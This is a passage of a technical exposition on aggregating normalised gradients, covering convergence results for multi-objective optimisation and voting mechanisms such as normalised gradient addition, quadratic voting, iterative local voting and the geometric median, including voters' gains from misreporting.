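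The rule can't worsen every objective at once. The relative rates add up to $\sum_i u_i \cdot s = \lVert s \rVert^2$, so their average is positive whenever $s \neq 0$. In the example they add up to $1.4 + 1.4 - 0.2 = 2.6$.

The rule may also keep moving at points that are already Pareto stationary. Suppose the two agents in the plane are joined by a third with its ideal point at $c = (2, 3.46)$, so that $a$, $b$ and $c$ form an equilateral triangle. Every point of the triangle is Pareto optimal. At $(2, 0)$, where the rule stopped with two agents, their normalised gradients still cancel, so the third agent's gradient moves the rule towards $c$. It stops only at the centre, $(2, 1.15)$, where the three normalised gradients are 120 degrees apart. The first two agents end up 2.31 from their ideal points instead of 2, while the third agent's distance falls from 3.46 to 2.31. The rule ends at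 the same centre from any other starting point, provided the steps shrink suitably.

Resting points are typically isolated when there are three or more objectives and at least two parameters. The condition $s = 0$ gives one equation per parameter, and a system with as many equations as unknowns usually has isolated solutions. With two objectives, however, $u_1 + u_2$ is always perpendicular to $u_1 - u_2$, so one equation is redundant and the solutions form a curve.

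When each objective is the squared distance to an agent's ideal point, the resting point is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the ideal points. *Directional equilibria* (Chung and Duggan, 2018) extends this idea from statistics to voters with more general preferences. If three ideal points form a triangle with an angle above 120 degrees, the geometric median is the corner at that angle. The agent at that corner has a zero gradient there, so under the convention of step 3 the other two agents' gradients move the point away, and the next step moves it back. With a fixed step size, the point keeps moving around the corner indefinitely. It settles only if the steps shrink.

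There can be more than one isolated resting point. In *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2018) asked people recruited online to adjust the US federal budget in small steps. One version limited the Euclidean length of each step, so a person moving in their preferred direction approximately took a normalised gradient step. Each of three groups, with about 200 people per group, started from two different budgets. Both starts led to roughly the same budget within a group, but the three groups settled at two different budgets overall. The step limit shrank over time, but Garg and colleagues checked that people's moves had come to nearly cancel out, so the shrinking limit alone doesn't explain the result. The result fits a rule with several resting points, although the groups may also have differed by chance in what their members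 wanted.

### Why convergence is hard to prove

In general, no function $F$ has $s$ as its gradient, so the rule is not gradient descent on a single objective. We therefore can't directly reuse the ordinary proof that gradient descent converges, which relies on the objective falling at every step.

If a vector field is the gradient of a smooth function, its matrix of partial derivatives is symmetric, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of one objective $f$, and let $u = \nabla f / \ell$ be its normalised gradient. Differentiating $u$ gives the matrix

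$$Du = \frac{1}{\ell}\,\big(I - u u^{\top}\big)\, H .$$

This is symmetric only if $Hu$ is a multiple of $u$. Along a path that follows $u$ at unit speed, the direction changes at the rate $(Du)\,u = \frac{1}{\ell}(I - uu^\top)Hu$, which is zero exactly when $Hu$ is a multiple of $u$. A normalised gradient field is therefore curl-free only where its flow lines are straight.

We can test this on $f(x, y) = x^2 + 4y^2$. Its normalised gradient is $(x,\ 4y)/r$ with $r = \sqrt{x^2 + 16y^2}$, and its curl is

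$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\!\left(\frac{4y}{r}\right) - \frac{\partial}{\partial y}\!\left(\frac{x}{r}\right) = \frac{-4xy + 16xy}{r^3} = \frac{12\,xy}{r^3}.$$

This curl is zero only on the two axes. The flow lines are the curves $y = cx^4$, which bend everywhere off the axes. The original gradient $(2x, 8y)$ has no curl, so the curl comes entirely from dividing by a varying length. If we add the normalised gradient of a round bowl, whose flow lines are straight, the sum still has curl $12xy/r^3$. Curls from different objectives can cancel, but there is usually no reason for them to.

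A rule can converge even if it isn't gradient descent on any function. With two objectives, every small enough step decreases each $f_i$, whether or not the update field has curl. With three or more, this is no longer guaranteed, so we have to look for another quantity that always decreases.

If each agent's cost is the distance to an ideal point, the gradient already has length one, its flow lines are straight, and the rule is exactly gradient descent on the total distance. The rule is also gradient descent on the total distance if the costs are increasing functions of distance, because normalising gives the same unit gradients. Garg and colleagues prove convergence to the minimum of the average distance even when each step uses only one randomly chosen voter, as long as the steps shrink in proportion to $1/t$.

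Another case is a set of convex objectives that differ only by linear terms, so that all of them have the same matrix $H$ at every point. The gradient of the length $\ell_i$ is $H u_i$, and so the total length $\sum_i \ell_i$ changes at the rate

$$-\Big(\sum_i H u_i\Big) \cdot s = -\,s^{\top} H s .$$

If $H$ is positive definite, this is negative until $s = 0$, so the total gradient length falls along the path even if the flow lines are bent. This covers quadratic costs in which everyone has a different ideal point but the same trade-offs between issues. In 2018, Garg and colleagues listed this case among the few with a convergence proof and described the general question as open.

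For convex objectives of two parameters, we can at least exclude closed loops. In the plane, the divergence of $u_i$ is $t^{\top} H_i t/\ell_i$, where $t$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $u_i$. If $H_i$ is positive definite, this divergence is positive, so the field $s$ has a net outward flow across the boundary of any region. But if the rule followed a closed loop in the limit of small steps, $s$ would run along the loop and nothing would cross it, a contradiction. With three or more parameters, a loop doesn't enclose a region, so the argument doesn't apply.

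Garg and colleagues also prove a weaker general result. If voters arrive at random, steps shrink as $1/t$, and the average normalised gradient varies continuously, the path can converge only to a point where that average is zero. The step lengths sum to infinity, so near any other point the nonzero average gradient would eventually carry the path away.

### A convergence rate for two objectives

Hu and colleagues prove a theorem that covers many aggregation rules at once. It puts two conditions on the update direction $d$. First, $d$ must be a weighted average of the gradients. Second, it must not conflict with any of them, so $g_i \cdot d \ge 0$ for every $i$. Let $F = \sum_i f_i$, assume that $F$ is never negative, and let $L$ bound how fast its gradient changes. With steps $x^+ = x - d/L$, they show that

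$$\min_{t < T}\ \gamma(x_t) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2L\,F(x_0)}{T}} .$$

The proof is short. Write $d = \sum_i \lambda_i g_i$. Each $g_i \cdot d$ is nonnegative and each $\lambda_i$ is at most 1, so

$$\nabla F \cdot d = \sum_i g_i \cdot d \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i \cdot d = \lVert d \rVert^2 .$$

A step of $1/L$ therefore lowers $F$ by at least $\lVert d \rVert^2/(2L)$. Since $F$ is never negative, these reductions add up to at most $F(x_0)$, so at least one of the first $T$ is no larger than $F(x_0)/T$. At that step, $\lVert d \rVert$ is at most $\sqrt{2L F(x_0)/T}$, and so is $\lVert \gamma \rVert$, because $\gamma$ is never longer than $d$. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps, and no first-order method can improve on this rate in general, even with a single objective.

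For two objectives, the sum of normalised gradients satisfies the second condition, as the rate $1 + \cos\theta$ shows. To satisfy the first, we only need to rescale it:

$$d = \frac{s}{1/\ell_1 + 1/\ell_2} = \frac{\ell_2\, g_1 + \ell_1\, g_2}{\ell_1 + \ell_2} .$$

This weights each objective by the other's gradient length, the variant that *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* tests. In the running example, $d = (0.36, 0.73)$, which points the same way as $(0.4, 0.8)$. The theorem thus gives the two-objective rule a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, provided the step size is reset at each step to $\eta = \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{\ell_1\ell_2}{\ell_1+\ell_2}$.

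That step size is always below $\ell_1/L$ and $\ell_2/L$. If $L$ also bounds how fast each objective's gradient changes, the earlier condition on the step holds and both objectives fall at every step. Hu and colleagues need this decrease to prove a faster rate for convex objectives. They show that a weighted sum of the objectives, whose weights are the averages of those the rule used at each step, comes within a constant times $1/T$ of its minimum.

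Two features of the guarantee limit its practical value. The step shrinks as either gradient becomes short, so the method can stall near a point where one objective is flat and the other could still improve a lot. Such a point is nearly Pareto stationary by definition, so reaching it satisfies the theorem's guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the objectives' units, although the update direction doesn't. Multiplying one loss by 100 can make both $L$ and $F(x_0)$ up to 100 times as large.

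An experiment by Hu and colleagues with another aggregation rule, Nash-MTL, suggests that the rescaling also matters in practice. They trained a classifier to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with one objective for accuracy and two for fairness between groups. The standard implementation of Nash-MTL gives every update a length of 1, and it kept overshooting near Pareto stationary points. When they rescaled the same directions to be weighted averages of the gradients, training became smooth and $\gamma$ went to zero.

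### A repair for three or more objectives

In the example with three gradients, the sum conflicts with the third, so the theorem doesn't apply. Hu and colleagues show that projection fixes this. The directions that conflict with no gradient form a set called the dual cone,

$$\{\, d : g_i \cdot d \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i \,\},$$

and the repair replaces the proposed direction with the closest point in this set. If the proposal is a weighted average of the gradients, the projected direction has the same $1/\sqrt{T}$ guarantee. The projection works by adding positive multiples of the gradients that the proposal would harm, and it adds only enough to bring their rates up to zero.

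For the three gradients, the proposal $(1.4, 0.8)$ has an inner product of $-0.2$ with $u_3$. Adding $0.2\,u_3$ gives $(1.28, 0.96)$, which is perpendicular to $u_3$. (Dividing the proposal by a positive number to make it a weighted average would divide the result by the same number.)

| Direction | Rate for objectives 1 and 2 | Rate for objective 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of normalised gradients, (1.4, 0.8) | 1.4 | −0.2 |
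| After projection, (1.28, 0.96) | 1.28 | 0 |
| Earlier common descent direction, (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

After the projection, the direction no longer worsens the third objective to first order, but it doesn't improve it either. A step of finite size may still make that objective slightly worse because of curvature. Hu and colleagues note that if every objective has to fall at every step, a direction on the edge of the dual cone needs an extra safeguard, such as a search over step sizes.

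The repair also changes where the rule stops. Suppose a point is Pareto stationary with every weight positive, so $\sum_i \lambda_i g_i = 0$. For any $d$ in the dual cone, the products $g_i \cdot d$ are nonnegative and their weighted sum is zero, so each is zero and $d$ is perpendicular to every gradient. Hu and colleagues show that the projected direction, which lies in this cone, is also a combination of the gradients, so it is perpendicular to itself and must be zero. The repaired rule therefore stops at every such point. In the triangle, it stops as soon as it gets inside instead of continuing to the centre, so the outcome again depends on the start, as it does with two objectives. A designer has to choose between avoiding known harm to any objective and reaching a balance that doesn't depend on where training began, because moving between Pareto optimal points with different objective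 values always makes some objective worse.

### Taking the shortest vector instead of the sum

Yin (2025), in *Multiobjective Balanced Gradient Flow*, analyses a close relative of the rule in continuous time, where $x$ moves smoothly instead of in steps. The motivation is the minimum-norm direction, the shortest weighted average of the original gradients. It can't be longer than the shortest gradient, so one objective with a gradient of length 0.01 slows down progress on all of them. Yin instead takes the shortest vector in the convex hull of

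$$\frac{g_i}{\ell_i + \varepsilon}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m,$$

and moves $x$ against it. With a single objective, normalising changes only the speed along the path. With several it changes the path too.

For two objectives and $\varepsilon = 0$, this method is the same as summing the normalised gradients, but at half the speed, because the point closest to zero on the segment between two unit vectors is its midpoint, $(u_1 + u_2)/2$. With more objectives the two methods differ. The shortest vector never has a negative inner product with a gradient, so no objective rises along Yin's path, and the path stops at every Pareto stationary point.

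Yin proves that for convex objectives the path converges to a weakly Pareto optimal point. To measure progress, the paper uses the largest amount by which some other point could beat $x$ on every objective at once, and this falls at least as fast as a constant times $1/t$. For nonconvex objectives, the length of the shortest vector satisfies

$$\min_{0 \le \tau \le t} \lVert v(x(\tau)) \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\min_i \big(f_i(x_0) - \inf f_i\big)}{\varepsilon\, t}} ,$$

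where $v$ is the shortest vector. The assumptions are that the gradients are bounded and don't change too fast, and that the set of points at least as good as any given one is bounded.

The constant $\varepsilon$ appears in the denominator, so reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the bound ten times as large. Yin also states a version for $\varepsilon = 0$, which replaces $\varepsilon$ with the largest gradient length. But the proof requires a lower bound on the gradient lengths, and the largest length is not one. The nonconvex rate is therefore reliable only when $\varepsilon$ is positive or the gradients are bounded away from zero.

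For discrete steps, Yin shows that every objective falls if the step is shorter than $2(\ell_i + \varepsilon)/L_i$ for each $i$. For two objectives, this agrees with the condition $\eta < \ell_i/L_i$ above, since the shortest vector is half the sum. Both conditions require the step to shrink with the shortest gradient, unless $\varepsilon$ keeps the limit on the step above a fixed minimum.

Jiang (2026), in *Auto-conditioned Gradient Descent Methods for Multiobjective Optimization*, avoids this by dividing each gradient by an estimate of $L_i$ instead of by its length. The estimate compares how much $f_i$ actually changed in the last step with what the linear approximation predicted:

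$$\hat L_i = \frac{2\,\big(f_i(x^{+}) - f_i(x) - g_i \cdot (x^{+} - x)\big)}{\lVert x^{+} - x \rVert^2} .$$

The method then takes the shortest vector in the convex hull of the rescaled gradients. Multiplying an objective by ten multiplies both its gradient and $\hat L_i$ by ten, so units still make no difference once the estimates reflect the function. Unlike a normalised gradient, the rescaled gradient shrinks as its objective approaches a minimum. For a round quadratic bowl, it is the vector from the bottom to $x$. Jiang proves convergence rates of $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ steps for nonconvex objectives and $1/k$ for convex ones, without needing to know $L_i$ in advance or try several step sizes. On several test problems, the method took fewer iterations and less computing time than the minimum-norm direction with a search over step sizes.

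## Using the rule to settle a choice among people

A survey can show which way someone wants a policy to move and how they would trade one policy off against another, but not easily how much they would gain on a scale that also applies to everyone else. The lengths of people's gradients are therefore usually unknown, and economists proposed summing normalised gradients to set policy without knowing these lengths.

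### Normalised gradient addition

Benjamin and colleagues designed their mechanism to adjust policy from the status quo, and later named it normalised gradient addition. Suppose the policy $x$ consists of spending on national parks and a tax on spirits. A respondent wants more of both, and would just accept three units less of the tax in exchange for four units more of park spending. The change $(4, -3)$ leaves this person indifferent, so the direction they most want is perpendicular to it, which is $(0.6, 0.8)$. That direction is their vote. In general, agent $i$ votes for

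$$v_i = -\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert}.$$

The designers describe the rest of the procedure in the USC Schaeffer Center's *Repairing Democracy* (2016). An official adds up the votes, moves the policy a small step in the direction of the total, and repeats this until the votes balance.

Benjamin and colleagues list four properties of the mechanism. It is symmetric, so exchanging two respondents' answers makes no difference. It is ordinal, because it uses only the orientation of each person's indifference surfaces, the sets of policies they like equally. It is local, so nobody has to imagine a policy far from the current one. It is also "first-order strategy-proof", meaning that the gain from misreporting is second order in the step length. Halving the step halves the effect of a person's vote but cuts the most they can gain by lying to a quarter or less.

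### Why an honest vote is the best vote

Under a plain sum of reported gradients, an agent can gain influence by reporting a longer gradient. The mechanism prevents this by limiting every vote to length one. Within that limit, an agent may submit any vector $v$, including a dishonest one.

Let $V$ be the sum of everyone else's votes. The policy moves by $\eta(V + v)$, so to first order the agent's cost changes by

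$$\eta\, g_i \cdot V + \eta\, g_i \cdot v .$$

The agent controls only the second term. An inner product is at least minus the product of the two vectors' lengths, so $g_i \cdot v \ge -\lVert g_i \rVert$, and the only vote that reaches this minimum is $-g_i/\lVert g_i \rVert$. The agent therefore does best by voting honestly, however the others vote.

Curvature adds a small correction because an agent's preferred direction turns as the policy moves. An agent who foresees the move could vote for the direction they will want at the end of the step. If the direction turns by 5 degrees, the honest vote still achieves $\cos 5^\circ$ of the best possible effect, so foresight adds about 0.4%.

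The argument covers a single step. Garg and colleagues call this property myopic incentive compatibility, because honesty is the best choice for someone who votes last. They note that a voter who thinks about later steps can sometimes do better by lying.

### The quadratic budget

The limit on a vote's length is a budget, $\sum_k v_k^2 \le 1$, where $v_k$ is the push on policy $k$. Each extra push on one policy uses more of the budget than the last, so agents do best by spreading their votes in proportion to how much they care about each policy. Garg and colleagues point out that other limits also make honesty the best choice for a single step, but the resulting votes contain less information. The table shows the best vote for someone whose gains from the two policies are in the ratio 3 to 4.

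| Limit on the vote | Best vote | What the vote reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Squares add up to at most 1 (Euclidean) | (0.6, 0.8) | Wanted direction and relative importance |
| Absolute values add up to at most 1 | (0, 1) | The most important policy and its wanted direction |
| Each entry at most 1 (per item) | (1, 1) | Wanted direction for each policy |

A weakness of the Euclidean budget is that it treats a unit of one policy as equivalent to a unit of another. The outcome therefore depends on the units of the policies, though not on the units of people's costs, and whoever chooses the policy units has some control over the result. In the earlier example of three agents with ideal points $(0, 0)$, $(4, 0)$ and $(2, 3.46)$, the rule stops at the centre of the triangle. If someone records the second policy in units a tenth of the size, each unit of it matters a tenth as much to everyone. The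 first two agents then put nearly all of their votes into the first policy, where they cancel out. The third agent's votes on the second policy outweigh theirs, so the rule ends at that agent's ideal point.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting uses the same arithmetic with money. Each person can buy any number of votes on a proposal, and $v$ votes cost $v^2$ dollars. After $v$ votes, the next one costs about $2v$ dollars, so someone who values each vote at $b$ dollars stops at $v = b/2$. A person with ten times as much at stake buys ten times as many votes and pays a hundred times as much. Economists have proved that when these payments go to the other voters, large groups almost always choose the option with the highest total value in money.

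In normalised gradient addition, everyone has the same budget and can't spend it on anything else. Votes therefore show how much a person cares about one policy relative to another, but not whether that person cares more than their neighbour. Adding private money to the things a vote can change brings that comparison back. Suppose an agent chooses a push $z$ on a public decision and a payment $w$ to themselves, subject to $nz^2 + w^2 \le 1$, and values each unit of $z$ at $b$ dollars. Maximising $bz + w$ gives

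$$z = \frac{b}{n\sqrt{1 + b^2/n}}, \qquad w = \sqrt{1 - nz^2} \approx 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} n z^2 .$$

When $n$ is large, the push is almost proportional to $b$, and the agent pays an amount proportional to the square of the push. This is quadratic voting. For two people who value the decision at 1 and 3 dollars, the ratio of their pushes is 1.34 when $n = 1$ and 2.89 when $n = 100$. The comparison then depends on willingness to pay, so it has the problem described earlier that a dollar doesn't matter equally to rich and poor people.

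Both mechanisms have a precursor in a 1980 discussion paper by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser on choosing levels of public goods. In their scheme, each citizen divides the same number of points among the goods, and a citizen's influence on each good is the square root of the points assigned to it, so the points needed again grow with the square of the influence. Garg and colleagues report that researchers have since independently proposed the normalised-gradient procedure several times.

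### Voting on candidates

To apply normalised gradient addition to an election, its designers let $x$ be a list of notional probabilities, one for each candidate, which can be adjusted in small steps. Each voter rates the candidates from 0 to 100, and an official turns that voter's ratings into a vote by applying the equal-variance scaling described earlier.

Here that scaling amounts to normalising the gradient. If a voter's utilities for $K$ candidates are $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the gradient of expected utility is $(r_1, \dots, r_K)$. The probabilities must add up to one, so only the deviations from the mean matter, and their vector has length $\sqrt{K}$ times the standard deviation. This length is the same at every $x$, so the rule follows one fixed weighted sum and avoids the convergence problems of the general case. The candidate with the highest total of standardised utilities wins.

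The designers tried the rule with a survey panel on 18–21 March 2016, when five major-party candidates remained in the US presidential race. Hillary Clinton led when they counted only each respondent's favourite. Between the two eventual nominees, 459 respondents preferred her and 325 preferred Donald Trump. With standardised ratings, John Kasich came first, Bernie Sanders second and Trump last. The survey is weak evidence of what a real election would produce, because respondents knew that their answers wouldn't decide anything and the sample wasn't fully representative.

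The wording of the question affected the votes. Some respondents simply rated the candidates. Others set each rating by von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery method, with their favourite and least favourite candidates as the best and worst outcomes. In the lottery version, the most extreme standardised rating was negative for 345 respondents and positive for 133. In the simple version, it was negative for 120 and positive for 211. Fourth place also changed, from Ted Cruz in the simple version to Clinton in the lottery version.

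Elections also give voters a reason to be dishonest, because probabilities can't fall below zero. If most voters are going to eliminate a candidate anyway, someone who also votes strongly against that candidate wastes part of their budget. The same happens with any policy that has reached a legal limit. If a person's honest vote is $(0.6, 0.8)$ but others are holding the first policy at its maximum, only the 0.8 has any effect, and it is worth $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ in units of their gradient's length. Voting $(0, 1)$ is worth 0.8, which is 25% more, and this gain doesn't become negligible as the steps shrink. The USC Schaeffer Center post suggests voting in several stages, so that people can see who is still in contention, or gradually reducing the weight of ratings for candidates who are losing.

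### Where the votes balance

Chung and Duggan use the term "directional equilibrium" for a point where the normalised gradients sum to zero. Such points exist under mild assumptions and are Pareto optimal. They also have a continuity property called a closed graph, which means that if people's preferences converge to a limit and a sequence of corresponding equilibria also converges, its limit is an equilibrium for the limiting preferences. Chung and Duggan also show that directional equilibria can result from a local contest in which voters try to push the policy their own way.

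Their results also connect these points with the majority core, the set of policies that no majority would vote to replace. With an odd number of voters and smooth preferences, an interior point usually belongs to the core only if one voter is satisfied there and the others pair off with opposite gradients. Opposite gradients cancel when each is normalised to length one, so a core point of this kind is also a directional equilibrium.

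Such exact pairing is rare, however, and the reverse implication fails. At the centre of the equilateral triangle, the three votes cancel, but a majority, the first two agents, would prefer to move to $(2, 0)$, where their distances fall from 2.31 to 2. The second and third agents would then vote to move again, and majority voting may never settle.

Voting on directions instead of policies doesn't solve this. Matthews (1978), in *Directional and Static Equilibrium in Social Decision Processes*, modelled a society that can change only gradually, where voters rank each direction by its inner product with their own gradient. He used "directional equilibrium" to mean a direction of change that is stable under political competition, which differs from Chung and Duggan's meaning. With more than three policy dimensions, majority rule usually has no such direction, because for any direction some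 majority prefers another. Adding the votes as vectors always gives either a direction or a reason to stop.

### Ideal points and the geometric median

When each agent's cost depends only on how far the policy is from an ideal point $a_i$, the rule descends the total distance and stops at the geometric median. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the point where the pulls balance when everyone pulls towards their own ideal with the same force. The median is unique unless all the ideal points lie on one line.

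Normalising breaks down at an agent's own ideal point, where the distance has a sharp corner. Suppose the policy is at $a_k$ and moves a small distance $t$ in a direction $d$. Agent $k$'s distance rises by $t$. The total distance for the others changes by $t\,d \cdot \sum_{i \ne k} u_i$, where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s normalised gradient, and the most it can fall is $t$ times the length of that sum. The policy therefore rests at $a_k$ exactly when

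$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i \ne k} u_i \Big\rVert \le 1 .$$

In effect, an agent who has reached their ideal point can push back with any force up to 1. With three agents, the sum of the other two unit vectors has length at most 1 when the angle between them is at least 120 degrees, so the geometric median of a triangle's corners lies at the corner with such an angle. Treating the satisfied agent's vote as zero removes this resistance and causes the jitter described earlier.

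If $m$ agents share an ideal point, the 1 becomes $m$. When more than half of all agents share an ideal point, the geometric median is always that point, because the other agents can't outweigh them. For the same reason, a minority can't move the geometric median to any point it chooses. A single agent can do that to the average, which is the point where the plain sum of gradients is zero when costs are squared distances. With 100 agents, one agent can move the average by one unit by shifting their own report by 100 units.

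### Iterative local voting

Garg and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in which nobody computes a gradient. A randomly chosen voter sees the current policy and moves it to their favourite point within a limited distance. The next voter starts from there, and the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The table above lists the three kinds of limit.

Their theorems match each kind of limit with a type of cost. If the cost is the sum of the absolute differences from the ideal point, its gradient is $+1$ or $-1$ for every policy. A voter with a per-item limit changes every policy by the full allowance, which is a gradient step. Similarly, a Euclidean limit suits Euclidean distance, and a limit on the total absolute change suits a cost equal to the largest single difference. In all three cases, the procedure converges with probability one to the combination of policies with the lowest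 average cost, even though voters reveal only what they prefer.

The Euclidean limit also works when people give different weights to several parts of a decision, such as the locations of several public buildings on a map. Each person wants to minimise a weighted sum of distances, one for each building. The procedure minimises the average of these sums after rescaling each person's weights so that their squares add up to one. Weights of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, and so do weights of 30 and 40.

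With a per-item limit, the procedure converges to the median of the voters' ideal levels for each policy, as long as each voter's cost is a sum of convex functions, one for each policy. Garg and colleagues note that no method based only on voters' choices can minimise total cost in general, because the choices stay the same when someone's cost is rescaled.

### An experiment with the US budget

Garg and colleagues tested all three limits in the US budget experiment mentioned earlier, which involved over 2,000 American workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers adjusted income tax and spending on defence, on healthcare, and on transport, science and education combined. The budget didn't have to balance, but the screen showed the resulting deficit.

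Each limit had three groups with two starting budgets each, making six runs per limit. The policy moved to the average of every ten submissions, and the limit shrank after about every 60 submissions. The schedule was slow because the first few voters had too much influence in pilot studies.

With the Euclidean limit, the runs agreed within each group but not between groups. With the limit on total absolute change, some runs by the same group disagreed with each other. With the per-item limit, all six runs quickly converged on one budget and stayed there.

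The per-item result makes it less likely that the Euclidean groups differed only by chance in what their members wanted, because three other groups of the same size, recruited the same way, showed no such difference. It doesn't rule out chance, since different people took part and the two limits respond to different features of their preferences.

Another group of workers stated their ideal budget directly. The per-item runs ended almost exactly at the medians of these answers, except for healthcare. This supports the theorem, but the results may also agree because both groups stayed close to the 2016 budget. The stated ideals clustered at that budget, which was the sliders' default, and workers in the other runs saw how far each item was from its 2016 level.

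Many people also didn't use their full allowance under the per-item limit, although a larger move in one item didn't restrict the others. Among those who were far from their stated ideal and wrote longer explanations than usual, only about 40% made the largest allowed move. People moved an average of 74% of the allowance on the two items they ranked most important and 61% on the two least important. Garg and colleagues conclude that people are nearly indifferent across wide ranges, whereas the convergence theorems for the Euclidean limit assume that everyone always has a definite direction.

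Per-item voting was also the quickest to understand and carry out, and the Euclidean version was the slowest. But under a per-item limit, someone who cares intensely about defence and slightly about healthcare can push equally hard on both, so most of the information about relative importance is lost. The median of each item can also be a poor compromise. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of three voters with ideal points $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$. The per-item medians are $(0, 0, 0)$, while the geometric median is $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. If the voters care about Euclidean distance, the per-item result isn't Pareto optimal, because moving to the geometric median reduces everyone's distance from 1 to 0.82.

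The per-item median has the advantage of being strategy-proof when people judge an outcome by its distance from their ideal point. In two dimensions, it and its close variants are the only continuous strategy-proof rules that treat voters alike, so the geometric median can't be strategy-proof.

### What a voter can gain by lying

El-Mhamdi and colleagues study how much a voter can gain by misreporting their ideal point when the outcome is the geometric median. They measure the gain as the ratio of the voter's distance from the outcome when honest to their distance after the best possible lie.

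The first example has three voters. One voter's ideal point is $(0, 0)$, and another's is so far to the right that this voter's pull is always horizontal. The third voter's true ideal point is $(0, 3.46)$. Three unit pulls cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart, so if the third voter reports $(0, h)$, the outcome is $(h/(2\sqrt{3}),\ h/2)$.

| Report | Outcome | Distance from (0, 3.46) |
|---|---|---|
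| (0, 3.46), honest | (1, 1.73) | 2 |
| (0, 5.20), best lie | (1.5, 2.60) | 1.73 |

The ratio is $2/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.15. This is consistent with first-order strategy-proofness, because from any given position an honest vote is still the third voter's best single step. The lie helps the third voter only because the other voters' pulls change direction as the policy moves, which affects where the policy stops.

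A voter's pull on the policy stays the same when the policy moves straight towards or away from their ideal point, but turns when it moves sideways, so voters resist sideways movement more. If all voters but one have ideal points almost on a line, the remaining voter can move the policy easily along the line but hardly across it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use arrangements like this to prove that, in two or more dimensions, there is no general bound on the ratio by which a voter can gain from lying.

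Large gains require the liar's ideal point to be in a very particular place, so they also look at what happens in a large population. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the average distance at the median. If one more voter joins $N$ others and votes for $v$, the median moves by about

$$\delta = \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} v ,$$

because the others' pulls have to change by enough to balance the new vote. If the voter's ideal point is at $t$ relative to the old median, the best vote points along $H^{-1}(t - \delta)$, whereas the honest vote points along $t - \delta$. Suppose $H$ has eigenvalues 1 and 4, with the lower resistance along the first axis, and the target lies at 45 degrees from that axis. The best vote is then only 14 degrees from the axis.

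The gain depends on how much $H$ can turn a vector. For voters drawn independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the ratio is at most slightly above

$$\max_{y \ne 0} \frac{\lVert y \rVert\, \lVert Hy \rVert}{y \cdot Hy}$$

once the population is large enough. If $H$ resists equally in every direction, this is 1 and lying gains almost nothing. If its largest eigenvalue is $\Lambda$ times its smallest, the bound is between $(1 + \Lambda)/(2\sqrt{\Lambda})$ and $\Lambda$. For $\Lambda = 4$, it is at least 1.25.

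The ratio can overstate the problem for individuals. In a large population, one voter can move the median only by an amount proportional to $1/N$, so the ratio can be large only for someone whose ideal point is already extremely close to the outcome. Organised groups are a greater concern. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, 5,000 voters with the same target acted together alongside 500,000 sampled votes, and the group's gain grew as the distribution of votes became more elongated.

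A voter who lies gains most by exaggerating their position along the line where opinion is already most divided. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that this could escalate. If everyone exaggerates on the most divisive issue, the reported positions spread further along that line and voters gain even more by exaggerating further, until they in effect vote only on that issue.

Their remedy, the skewed geometric median, stretches or compresses the policy space before measuring distance. It minimises

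$$\sum_i \lVert A(x - a_i) \rVert$$

for some matrix $A$, chosen to weaken pulls along the divisive directions. This makes deliberate use of the dependence on policy units that is a weakness elsewhere. If voters care equally about every direction, the aim is a matrix of second derivatives that is a multiple of the identity, and in a large population lying then gains almost nothing.

People may also care more about some directions than others, so that their loss is $\lVert M(x - a_i) \rVert$ for some matrix $M$. The second derivatives must then be proportional to $M^2$. (The paper's theorem gives $M^{1/2}$, but its general formula and worked example both require $M^2$.) No single choice of $A$ can satisfy this for voters who disagree about which issues matter most.

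Finding $A$ is difficult even when they agree, because changing $A$ moves the median, and the second derivatives have to be right at the new median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable matrix always exists, whether it is unique and how to compute it. An official would also have to estimate $A$ from the ideal points voters report, which would give voters another reason to misreport them.

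## Where equal influence becomes unfair

Agents can differ in how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, even when nobody has measured the difference. When they do, equal influence lets small gains for some agents outweigh large losses for others. The rule's result also depends on how we divide the objectives among agents and on the units of the parameters.

### Why the rule can't respond to intensity

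Applying a smooth function with a positive slope to an agent's cost multiplies the gradient by that slope, which cancels when we normalise. Every update is therefore the same for the original and transformed costs. For example, an agent with cost $x^2/2$ has a cost of 50 at $x = 10$. Replacing the cost with its exponential raises this to about $5 \times 10^{21}$ but doesn't change the agent's influence.

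The slope must be positive everywhere, because an increasing function can still be flat at a point. For example, $(f-2)^3$ increases with $f$ but has zero slope at $f = 2$, so an agent with this cost would lose its influence wherever $f = 2$.

### A minority with much at stake

Suppose three agents must agree on a number $x$. Two of them want 0 and each have a cost of $x^2/2$. The third wants 10 and has a cost of $50(x-10)^2$. Between 0 and 10, the normalised gradients are $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$, so the rule moves $x$ down to 0, and $x$ settles there if the steps shrink.

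The total cost is $x^2 + 50(x-10)^2$. Its derivative, $2x + 100(x-10)$, is zero at $x = 1000/102$, or about 9.8.

| Outcome | Cost to each of the first two | Cost to the third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$, the rule's choice | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| $x \approx 9.8$, the lowest total | 48.1 | 1.9 | 98 |

The total loss under this rule can be arbitrarily large compared with the alternative. If we replace the 50 with a larger number $c$, the rule still chooses 0, where the total loss is $100c$, although the total loss at 10 is only 100.

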